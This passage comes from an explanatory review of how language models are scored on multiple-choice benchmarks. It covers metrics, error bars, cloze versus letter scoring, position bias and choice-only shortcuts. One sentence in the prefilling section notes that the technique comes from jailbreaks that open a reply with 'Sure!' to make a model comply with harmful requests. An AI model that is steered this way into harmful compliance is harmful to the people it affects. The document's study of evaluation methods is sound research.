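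Multiple choice is so common in published results partly because it makes models easier to compare. Balepur and colleagues report that it accounts for 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard. But they also cite work in which the same models ranked differently under different prompts and scoring setups, so sharing the questions and answer key is not enough to make results comparable.

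### Accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, can mislead when one label is rare. In the version of ToxicChat that Alderete and colleagues used, 7.3% of the prompts are toxic, so a program that answers "safe" every time is 92.7% accurate but catches no toxic prompts.

Recall is the share of toxic prompts that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are toxic. F1 combines the two in a way that gives a low score if either is low:

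F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall on each class:

balanced accuracy = (share of toxic prompts flagged + share of safe prompts passed) / 2.

The program that always answers "safe" flags none of the toxic prompts and passes all the safe ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The table compares it with an invented filter that flags 80% of toxic prompts and 10% of safe ones.

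| Classifier | Toxic prompts in the data | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 7.3% | 92.7% | 0 | 50% |
| Invented filter | 7.3% | 89.3% | 0.52 | 85% |
| Invented filter | 50% | 85.0% | 0.84 | 85% |

Plain accuracy ranks the useless program above the filter. F1 does not, but it depends heavily on how common toxic prompts are. Balanced accuracy is the same for both mixtures, which makes it convenient for comparing datasets, but it does not show how often the filter's flags are wrong. A user would notice that when only 7.3% of prompts are toxic, about 61% of the prompts the filter flags are safe.

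A fixed set of labels makes precision, recall and F1 easy to compute, but the tester still has to decide which errors matter. On ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues measured a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7% for OpenAI's moderation tool, which missed most of the toxic prompts. HateBERT, a model for detecting abusive language, had a precision of 6.3% and a recall of 77.3%, so nearly everything it flagged was not toxic. Their F1 scores, 20.6% and 11.6%, don't show that the two systems made very different errors.

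### The chance level and the correction for guessing

A model that guesses blindly among k options is right 1/k of the time on average, which gives the tester a baseline for comparison. Before any training on the task, the two small models in Alderete and colleagues' study had balanced accuracies of 51.5% and 48.0%, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. Blind guessing almost never succeeds on an open question, but a model that knows the answer may also score zero if it fails to write it properly.

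The chance level also allows a correction for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share c of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

p = c + (1 − c) / k,

and solving for c gives

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Correcting for guessing turns an accuracy of 70% into (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% with four options and (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 66.7% with ten. Some exams make the same correction by deducting 1/(k − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer, where k is the number of options. On 100 four-option questions, 70 right and 30 wrong answers earn 70 − 30/3 = 60 marks.

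The correction is valid only if a model that cannot identify the answer is equally likely to pick any option. Partial knowledge breaks this assumption. A model that can always rule out two wrong options out of four, and picks at random between the other two, will average 50%. The correction turns this into 33%, although the model cannot fully identify any of the answers. A distractor that matches a common mistake can instead push the score below chance. In the earlier question about the list from 25 to 100, a model that always fails to add one will pick 75. On a test made up of such questions, it would score 0%, or −33% after the correction. Shortcuts in the wording of the options can also raise a score above chance without any knowledge of the subject.

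If every question has the same number of options, the correction leaves the ranking of models unchanged. It is mainly useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. Balepur and colleagues favour scoring rules that gather more information, such as asking for a confidence in each option or letting the model abstain. Exams for people rarely use such rules, partly because they can make students anxious, but Balepur and colleagues do not consider this a problem for language models.

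### Error bars and repeated tests

When every answer is either right or wrong, the uncertainty of a score depends only on the accuracy p and the number of questions n. An answer worth 1 or 0 has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging n independent answers divides that by n. The standard error is therefore

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.80 and n = 1,709, the standard error is √(0.16 / 1,709) = 0.0097, or about 1 percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 78.1% to 81.9%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the same accuracy has a standard error of 3.1 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

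The standard error of balanced accuracy depends mostly on the size of the rarer class. Alderete and colleagues' version of ToxicChat has 10,165 prompts, but only about 740 are toxic. The hypothetical filter's balanced accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.75 points, compared with 0.31 for its plain accuracy.

The formula treats the questions as independent draws from a much larger pool, so it can understate the standard error when questions are related. The reading test DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads one passage may get several answers wrong. Miller (2024) reports in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that allowing for this raised the standard error for Anthropic's models from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

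Miller recommends comparing two models question by question. If r is the correlation between their scores on individual questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

If two models each have a standard error of 0.97 points, the standard error of the difference between them is 1.37 points if r is ignored and 0.97 if r is 0.5. A 2-point lead is within the margin of error in the first case and just outside it in the second.

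These formulas also work for free-form answers that a grader has marked right or wrong. But a closed format also lets the tester remove the randomness of sampling. If a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.7, the tester can award 0.7 points instead of sampling an answer that earns 1 or 0. In Miller's example, where these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this cuts the variance of the average score by two-thirds. Greedy decoding also removes the randomness, but it rounds 0.7 up to 1 and, on a true/false question, 0.4 down to 0. The scores then vary so much between questions that the total variance is no lower than with sampling. The probability method works only if the model answers without reasoning first.

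This kind of error bar accounts only for the choice of questions. When Alderete and colleagues trained one of their classifiers 15 times with different random seeds, its scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, about twice the standard error from the test set. Automatic grading made it practical to measure this variation. Their 108 trained models each labeled 57,669 prompts, producing more than six million labels, far too many for people to check.

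### Reliability and validity

Researchers in education distinguish between a test's reliability, which is how consistently it gives the same result when repeated under similar conditions, and its validity, which is how well it measures what the tester intended. Small error bars are evidence only of reliability. A spelling test, for example, might rank students in the same order every time and still be a poor measure of how well they write.

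Multiple choice became popular in education largely because it was efficient and reliable. Frederick Kelly introduced it in a Kansas reading test in 1914, the US Army used it on recruits in 1917, and scoring machines later replaced hand marking. *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place* (Hift, 2014) reviews the evidence from medical and other exams. A test of many short questions covers more of a subject than a few essays, and its marks don't depend on the examiner. In one final medical exam with structured written questions, examiners' marks differed significantly on half the questions. Hift also cites a study of university entrance exams in which a 75-minute multiple-choice test was as reliable as a three-hour written test that cost 300 times as much to mark.

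Scores on multiple-choice and written questions are highly correlated, although written questions are usually defended as more valid because producing an answer seems closer to real work than recognising one. A meta-analysis that Hift cites found an average correlation of 0.92 when both formats asked the same questions and 0.85 when the questions differed. The correlation also varies by subject. In one set of school exams, it was 0.94 for algebra and biology, 0.83 for US government and 0.74 for English. *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer, 1993) found that the written parts of two college-level exams, in chemistry and US history, added little information to the multiple-choice parts. Hift concludes that medical schools should consider dropping open-ended questions from their final exams.

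A high correlation means the same students do well in both formats, but not that they get the same scores. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, pooled six groups of students who had answered both multiple-choice questions and questions requiring a written answer of one to four words. The overall difference in scores was not significant. After Sher and colleagues removed one outlying group, scores on the written questions were 0.86 standard deviations lower, as expected if the options provide hints. The remaining five groups came from only two studies, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

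The case that multiple choice is more reliable is also weaker when the alternative is very short answers. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* describes a trial with 375 Dutch medical students in two courses. It measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when a test's questions rank students consistently. Alpha was 0.74 for very short answers and 0.57 for multiple choice in one course, and 0.87 and 0.83 in the other. Reviewing all the students' answers to a very short answer question took about two minutes. Much of the advantage of multiple choice in the older studies may therefore be an advantage over essays in particular.

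The statistical reasons for asking many short questions apply to models as well as to students. The correlations may not hold for models, because they depend on how the ability to recognise an answer and the ability to produce one vary together among people. Researchers have to measure the correlations separately for language models.

### Following a model through pretraining

During pretraining, developers want to test a model repeatedly, at a stage when it may continue a question instead of answering it. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to listed answers avoids this problem, and Balepur and colleagues note that researchers scored early language models this way because the models followed instructions poorly. This method is also faster, because a model can score a supplied answer in one pass through the network but needs a separate pass for every token it writes.

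Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, tested whether multiple-choice versions of generative benchmarks give similar results to the originals. They converted four benchmarks, covering mathematics, factual knowledge, reading comprehension and code, and ran both versions on saved checkpoints of eight base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For distractors they used either answers to other questions or plausible errors. One question asks which European country first abolished capital punishment, and the benchmark's answer is Norway. The first method produced the distractors "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6", while a language model suggested Germany, Italy and Poland. The prompts did not list the options, because the study used cloze scoring, with length normalisation. Hangya and colleagues also tried a version that recorded only the log-likelihood of the correct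 answer.

The table uses the plausible distractors, except for SQuAD, where the distractors are other answers from the same article. The correlations over training are calculated across each model's checkpoints, then averaged across models. The times are for one checkpoint, averaged over three model sizes.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice, correlation over training | Multiple choice, correlation of model rankings | Correct answer only, correlation over training | Minutes, written → multiple choice |
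|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 14.8 → 7.1 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.58 | 30.5 → 2.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 71.7 → 12.9 |
| HumanEvalPack (code) | 0.86 | 0.70 | −0.19 | 114.9 → 0.9 |

Multiple-choice scores tracked the scores for written answers fairly well on all four benchmarks. The likelihood of the correct answer alone tracked them only in mathematics, where the answers included the reasoning steps. On TriviaQA, that likelihood fell even as the models got better at writing the correct answer. Multiple choice was more than 35 times faster on average, mostly because of the speed-up on code. In mathematics, it took about half as long as having the models write their answers.

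The correlations over training are less impressive than they look, because almost any two measures of ability will rise together as a model trains. MMLU, a separate test, tracked written TriviaQA scores about as well (0.85) as TriviaQA's own multiple-choice version did. The yes/no test BoolQ correlated at 0.79 with written SQuAD scores over training, but its ranking of the models correlated at −0.30 with SQuAD's. The rankings are also shaky because they seem to cover only five models. Hangya and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for a rank correlation of 0.90, which fits a comparison of five models. With eight, the p-value would be about 0.002.

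Multiple-choice scores can also miss when a model improves. On GSM8K, they rose early in training and then levelled off, while scores on written answers jumped late. The two kinds of score may agree much less when the tasks differ as well as the format. On *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2* (2024), which ranks Korean language models, scores on probability-based tasks correlated at only 0.33 with scores on tasks that required writing.

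Hangya and colleagues recommend keeping some written tests. They used a model's three previous checkpoints to relate its multiple-choice and written scores, then predicted its latest written score from its latest multiple-choice score, with an average error of 2.5 to 5.4 points.

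## Do different ways of scoring a multiple-choice question agree?

A model can get very different scores on the same multiple-choice test depending on how its answers are scored. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard gave Llama 3 8B 60.2%, while Meta, the model's developer, reported 78.6%. Both put 25 solved examples in the prompt, but *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) points out that the leaderboard used cloze scoring and Meta used option letters. The scoring method also affects comparisons between models. Llama 2 13B was less than a point behind Llama 3 8B on the leaderboard, but 11 points behind in Meta's results.

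"Multiple-choice accuracy" can refer to at least three measurements. One of Gu and colleagues' sample questions asks what Earth's core is mainly made of, with basalt, iron, magma and quartz as options A to D. First-token scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters, while cloze scoring leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities of the four words. The tester can also let the model write a reply, such as "The core is mostly iron, so the answer is B", and extract the choice from it.

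### Option letters and cloze scoring

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares letter scoring with cloze scoring on 22 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. The table gives average accuracy with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Options | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 4 | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 4 | 77.8% | 41.5% |
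| MMLU (57 subjects) | 4 | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 4 | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 5 | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 4 | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 2 | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank) | 2 | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Models scored higher with letter scoring on the question-answering benchmarks, and higher with cloze scoring on the three benchmarks that involve completing a text. Lee and colleagues suggest that completing a text resembles pretraining, whereas a question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without its options. On HellaSwag, a reader who saw only the letter scores might conclude that the models could barely do the task.

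The size of the gap depends partly on how cloze answers are scored. Lee and colleagues used length normalisation, but Gu and colleagues found that the PMI correction, which adjusts for how likely an option is without the question, worked best on OpenBookQA for all 15 of their models. The 30-point gap on that benchmark is therefore probably larger than it would have been with the PMI correction. Solved examples also narrowed the gaps, but often did not close them, even when ten were given.

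Models learn to use option letters during training. Gu and colleagues found that OLMo-7B-0424's letter scores on MMLU stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion training tokens, while its cloze scores were already informative. The letter scores later overtook the cloze scores, which levelled off. Fully trained models show a similar pattern. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight of the 15 models were near chance with letters but above it with cloze scoring, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring. Scoring every model with letters would hide differences among the weak ones, and cloze scoring would understate the strong ones.

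Lee and colleagues also trained a small classifier to choose the format for each question, using examples of a given model's successes and failures in each format. Compared with using the better single format for every question, this raised average accuracy by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, but lowered it by 1.2 on MMLU. A classifier trained on people's judgments of which format was more natural mostly lowered accuracy, including by 17 points on OpenBookQA.

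These gains are hard to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer. If a model usually picks A when it sees letters, the classifier can learn to choose the letter format whenever A is correct. On WinoGrande, the procedure raised Qwen3 0.6B from 52.9%, close to chance, to 81.2%, while the larger Qwen3 8B Base reached 71.3%. A better format is unlikely to reveal that much ability in such a small model, so some of the improvement probably comes from including the answer's position in the classifier's input.

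### First tokens and written answers

Even when the model sees the letters, the most probable letter may differ from the one it writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happened in six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They used MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues, and presented each question ten times with the options in different orders. Their prompts ranged from simply asking the model to select one option to telling it to start with a single letter. To identify the choice in each survey reply, they fine-tuned a classifier that was 99% accurate on hand-labeled replies.

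On the survey questions, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% for Llama 2 7B to 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, since first-token scoring can assign an opinion to a model that declines to give one. Llama 2 7B refused to answer about half of the questions. Other mismatches occurred because the model began with a conversational opening such as "Sure", so first-token scoring compared letter probabilities where the model was not going to write a letter. First-token scores were also very sensitive to a sample question in the prompt that ended "Answer: C". With this sample, Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

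*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, added Gemma 7B. The table combines the two studies' results on MMLU, where the prompt asked for a single letter.

| Model | Mismatch rate | First-token accuracy | Written-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
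| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

(The follow-up gives 43.1% for Llama 2 7B's written answers.)

Two scoring methods can give similar accuracies even when they record different answers to many questions. For Mistral 7B v0.1, first-token scoring and scoring of the written answer disagreed on about one question in seven, but their accuracies differed by less than a percentage point. Written answers sometimes score lower. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written answers scored zero there, while first-token scoring still counted some of its choices as correct.

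The follow-up also tested whether typos, swapped words and reordered options changed the models' answers. It measured inconsistency by entropy, which is zero if the model always gives the same answer. When the options were reordered, Llama 2 7B's entropy was 1.04 for first tokens and 0.68 for written answers, and Gemma's was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral 7B v0.2, whose mismatch rate was low, both were 0.52. Written answers were more stable mainly in models whose first token often didn't match the written answer.

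In *Beyond Probabilities*, Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024) compared three types of prediction from each of ten models. The label-based prediction uses first-token scoring, and the generation-based prediction comes from the written reply. The sequence-based prediction is the option whose full text is most likely. It differs from cloze scoring because the prompt still lists the options. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 60.5% by generation, 55.7% by label and 27.0% by sequence.

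On MMLU, Llama 2 70B Chat scored 55.5% on its written answers, 56.6% on its label predictions and 61.2% on its sequence-based predictions. The label predictions matched 84.5% of the written answers, but the sequence-based predictions matched only 71.6%. A scoring method can therefore produce a higher score while being a worse guide to what the model tells a user.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, on 1,037 questions from law school admission tests. No model's accuracy differed significantly between a prompt that demanded only a letter and one that left the reply free. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.6% and 98.8%. This suggests that the form of the final reply matters little once a model has reasoned. It does not show that first-token scoring is reliable, because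 Ku took the answers from text in both conditions.

### Starting the model's answer for it

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) distinguishes two failures of first-token scoring. In misalignment, the most probable first token is not an option letter, as when the model begins "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, the first token matches an option letter but is used as an ordinary word. If the model writes "A possible answer could be C", first-token scoring records A instead of C.

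One proposed remedy, prefilling, starts the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. The technique comes from attacks on safety training, which use an opening such as "Sure!" to make a model comply with a harmful request. Prefilling raised average accuracy across 14 benchmarks for all eight models, by between 1.8 percentage points for Ministral 8B and 25.9 for Gemma 2 9B. Telling the model in the prompt to answer only with an option was less reliable. Prefilling lowered some individual scores, however. For example, Gemma 7B's accuracy on Moral Stories, a test of moral choices, fell from 77.5% to 64.3%.

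Misalignment was common, but it did not always lower accuracy much. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B's most probable first token was a valid letter only 9.5% of the time without prefilling and 99.3% with it. But when Cappelletti and colleagues compared only the letters' probabilities, accuracy was 63.1% without prefilling and 68.4% with it. Evidently, the correct letter was often the most probable of the letters even when the most probable token overall was not a valid letter. The letter probabilities were much less accurate for Gemma 2 9B, whose MMLU accuracy was 33.9% without prefilling and 72.1% with it.

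Prefilling makes it easier to find out which option a model can identify, but it also prevents the model from refusing or reasoning first, so the result may differ from its normal reply. Cappelletti and colleagues found that prefilled scores were often as high as those for freely written answers, but two methods can have the same accuracy and still give different answers to individual questions.

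### Errors in answer extraction

Scoring a written answer requires finding the choice in the text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions. They compared programs that search for fixed patterns, such as "The answer is:", with xFinder, a language model fine-tuned to extract answers. Four people also identified the choices in 1,000 replies.

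When the models reasoned before answering, the fixed patterns found no answer in 8.2% of replies overall and 11.3% of those on science and mathematics. These failures hid an apparent benefit of reasoning. Under pattern matching, average accuracy was 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with a prompt that fixed the answer format. With xFinder, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%.

xFinder agreed more closely with the human readers but made errors of its own. One model argued that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "B. Africa". The readers marked such replies as having no valid answer, while xFinder tended to accept the final choice. Molfese and colleagues constructed 1,000 replies with this kind of contradiction, and the larger version of xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them. Accepting the final letter is defensible if the test works like an exam, where only the marked option counts.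 It is harder to defend when a reply endorses several options in turn, and xFinder flagged only 10.9% of those.

A more serious problem is that the extractor may answer the question itself, so an evaluation can credit the model with the extractor's knowledge. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder deliberately ambiguous replies that selected no option. On one set, the larger version of xFinder still assigned a letter 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those letters were correct, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

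### Preferences for letters and positions

A model may also favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Counting how often the model chooses each letter gives only weak evidence of this bias. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system answered 50 questions and chose D 22 times. Taking a majority vote over three orderings of the options raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, but the system still chose D 20 times, so D may have been correct more often than the other letters.

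Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, avoid this ambiguity by asking each question once for every rotation of its options. With four options, the correct answer then appears once under each letter. A model that always chooses the same content will use all four letters equally often, so any imbalance must come from questions where its choice changes. Ok and colleagues prove that

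spread of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes between rotations. Positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. The left-hand side is the same standard deviation computed over all answers.

Suppose one model flips on 20% of questions and chooses A for 55% of its answers to them, and B, C and D for 15% each. The skew is 0.173, and the overall spread is 0.2 × 0.173 = 0.035. A second model flips on 40% of questions and chooses A for 40% of its answers to them, and B, C and D for 20% each. Its skew is 0.087, so the overall spread is again 0.035. Both models choose A 31% of the time overall, although the second flips twice as often.

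Ok and colleagues applied first-token scoring to 41 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. On benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy differed by 16.7 points on average depending on whether every correct answer was placed at the model's best letter or its worst. In 15.4% of comparisons between two models on the same benchmark, the order of the options determined which model scored higher.

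One correction, PriDe, estimates a model's preference for each letter and divides it out. It cut the 16.7-point range to 9.6 points but left the share of reversed rankings unchanged. Another method shows the options in their original and reversed order, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product. This cut the range to 8.2 points and the share of reversed rankings to 10.6%. It also raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer rose by 6.2 points.

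Some of this bias may come from first-token scoring. *Look at the Text* found that Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B showed less letter bias in their written answers than in their first tokens, even after PriDe had corrected the first-token results.

The preference is often small in recent models but has not disappeared. Ku found that shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on the reasoning models' accuracy, but scores near 99% leave little room for an effect. Every flip requires at least one wrong answer, so the flip rate cannot exceed the number of options times the error rate. For a model that is 98.8% accurate on five-option questions, the limit is 5 × 1.2% = 6%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba on four commercial models that detected position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

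Questions without a correct answer avoid this ceiling. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) put models in crisis scenarios with five possible actions in random order. In the escalation scenarios, Claude chose the first action in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, compared with the 20% expected without bias. The difference is statistically clear but small. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) hid the questions from several models and found that GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for any position, while Sonnet had a marked one.

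Option order can still have large effects on harder tests with more options. On the ten-option MMLU-Pro, *ABCD* (2026) found that many models did best with the original order and lost substantial accuracy after even minor changes to it. The paper attributes this to position bias, but models that had memorised the published questions might show the same pattern.

### What a common standard fixes

OLMES, which Gu and colleagues developed mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, specifies how to test base models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It sets the prompt wording and supplies five hand-picked solved examples for each benchmark, with a balanced mix of correct answers. It also requires a space before each option letter, because most tokenizers treat "A" after a space as a different token from "A" at the start of a line.

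OLMES corrects cloze scores differently depending on the benchmark. It uses PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and divides the score by the number of characters in the answer for five others. BoolQ and WinoGrande need no correction. Dividing by characters slightly improved some models' scores on BoolQ, but only because "yes" is one character longer than "no".

The standard does not cover reasoning before the answer or extracting the answer from free text, which now matter more for chat models than for base models.

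OLMES also requires testers to score each model using both option letters and cloze scoring, and to report the better result. This lets weak and strong models appear in one table, but neighbouring numbers may come from different scoring methods. On CommonsenseQA, for example, Llama 2 13B's 74.0% is a cloze score, while Llama 3 8B's 73.9% comes from option letters.

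## How much can a model get right from the answer options alone?

A multiple-choice score is evidence of knowledge only if the model needs the question to find the answer. Sometimes a model can find the right answer from a pattern in the options alone, called a choice-only shortcut. Researchers look for these shortcuts by hiding the question and having the model choose from the options.

### What the options can reveal

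One MMLU-Pro item asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine of the ten options are numbers with a unit, such as 2.3 J/K. The tenth is a bare 0, which is correct because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Someone who knows no thermodynamics could pick it as the odd one out. Gemma 3 27B calculated the gas's gain, about 2.9 J/K, left out the surroundings, and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. Chandak and colleagues, who give this example, also found a biology item whose correct option can be identified by its length, because it lists six cell components and each of the other nine lists three.

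A model can also infer the question from the options. In an example from *BenchMarker*, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three don't degrade, and answer that question. The second route uses the knowledge the item was meant to test.

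A model can sometimes pick the right option from knowledge of the subject, without guessing the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* studies a Ukrainian exam for judges. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first matches the Civil Code, so a model that knows the code has a reason to prefer it.

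Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave four open models, including Llama 2 70B, only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. Llama's 58.5% on HellaSwag was the highest score. To test for memorised answers, they showed the question but left the options blank or made them identical, and accuracy fell to about the baseline. They also had the models judge each option alone. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was lower than when the models saw the options together, which suggests that the models were comparing them.

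Newer models often seem to infer the missing question from the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks. GPT-5 reached 55.7% accuracy on ARC. The researchers also sampled written reasoning from three of the models, and some of it included a guess at the missing question. On ARC, the guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases where the model chose correctly and 9% of those where it chose wrongly. Written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer, and the researchers treat it as soft evidence.

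If inferring the question from the options is legitimate, raw choice-only accuracy overstates the problem. *BenchMarker* counts an item as having a shortcut only if models choose correctly without the question and also fail to reconstruct it. On TruthfulQA, this criterion lowered the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. But the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model trained on an item may reconstruct its question from memory, so the 6% could be too low.

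### Training a model on options alone

Prompting shows which patterns in the options a model happens to use. To find out how much information the options contain, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They used a benchmark's training set where one existed, and otherwise trained on half of the test set and measured accuracy on the other half. The last column applies the usual correction for guessing, so 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect score.

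| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Fine-tuning makes a large difference. When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, it scored 41% with fine-tuning and 23% with prompting alone. A model that has not trained on similar items will usually miss some of the clues in the options.

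MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU, and its ten options lower the expected score from blind guessing from 25% to 10%. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the added distractors, and if they differ in style from the original options, a classifier can learn to discard them. A classifier that discarded all six added options and then did as well as on MMLU would score 39%, close to the 41% observed on MMLU-Pro. This may be a coincidence, since the two tests don't contain the same questions, but other benchmarks fit the pattern. HellaSwag combines human-written correct endings with machine-written wrong ones. On an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options were all written by a language model, accuracy without the question was 61%.

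### Why repairs can fail

TruthfulQA originally had four options per question, and the correct one often stood out from the other three. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites Turner and Kurzeja's demonstration that a decision tree, a short sequence of simple rules, could pick the right option almost 80% of the time without reading the questions. TruthfulQA's developers responded with a second version that has only one wrong option per question. With two options there is no odd one out, but true statements still often differ in style from false ones, as Qwen3-4B's 83% accuracy shows.

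GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that its developers selected partly to make it harder to answer without the question. Prompted models do score lower on it without the question, but the fine-tuned model scored 93%, compared with 87% on the original. One reason may be that the selection removed the clues that prompted models use but left others that a trained model can learn. *BenchMarker* found that fewer items in GoldenSwag had differences in length that hint at the answer (43%, down from 52%), but more had grammatical mismatches between question and options (79%, up from 68%). The share of items with more than one correct answer also fell, from 18% to 4%. This improves the dataset, but it may also raise choice-only accuracy, because even a perfect classifier could lose marks on those items.

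*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* shows that a filter can work for one model but not for others. It presented only the options of 11,990 exam items to Claude Haiku 4.5 eight times, in random orders, and rejected items that Haiku got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Most of the other models scored about what would be expected from their preferences for certain letters. Two checks found no sign that GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro got its score by memorising the exam, which had been public since 2024. Stronger models seem to recognise more of the correct legal statements. If so, filtering with today's models will not prevent later models from answering items from the options alone.

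Rewriting the distractors lowered choice-only accuracy too far, to 16.8%, when chance is 25%. A score below chance means the options still give some information about the answer, because a model can do better by rejecting its first choice. The benefit is small, since guessing among the other three options would succeed 27.7% of the time. A German-language law exam avoided this problem because its options were references to statements in the question, such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question.

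### Does a model use a shortcut when it can see the question?

A model does not necessarily use every clue in the answer options. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options but have different answers. For example, "the sun" is correct for one question and "the rain" for the other. A model that uses only the options and picks the same one for both questions gets exactly one question in each pair right, so its accuracy is 50%.

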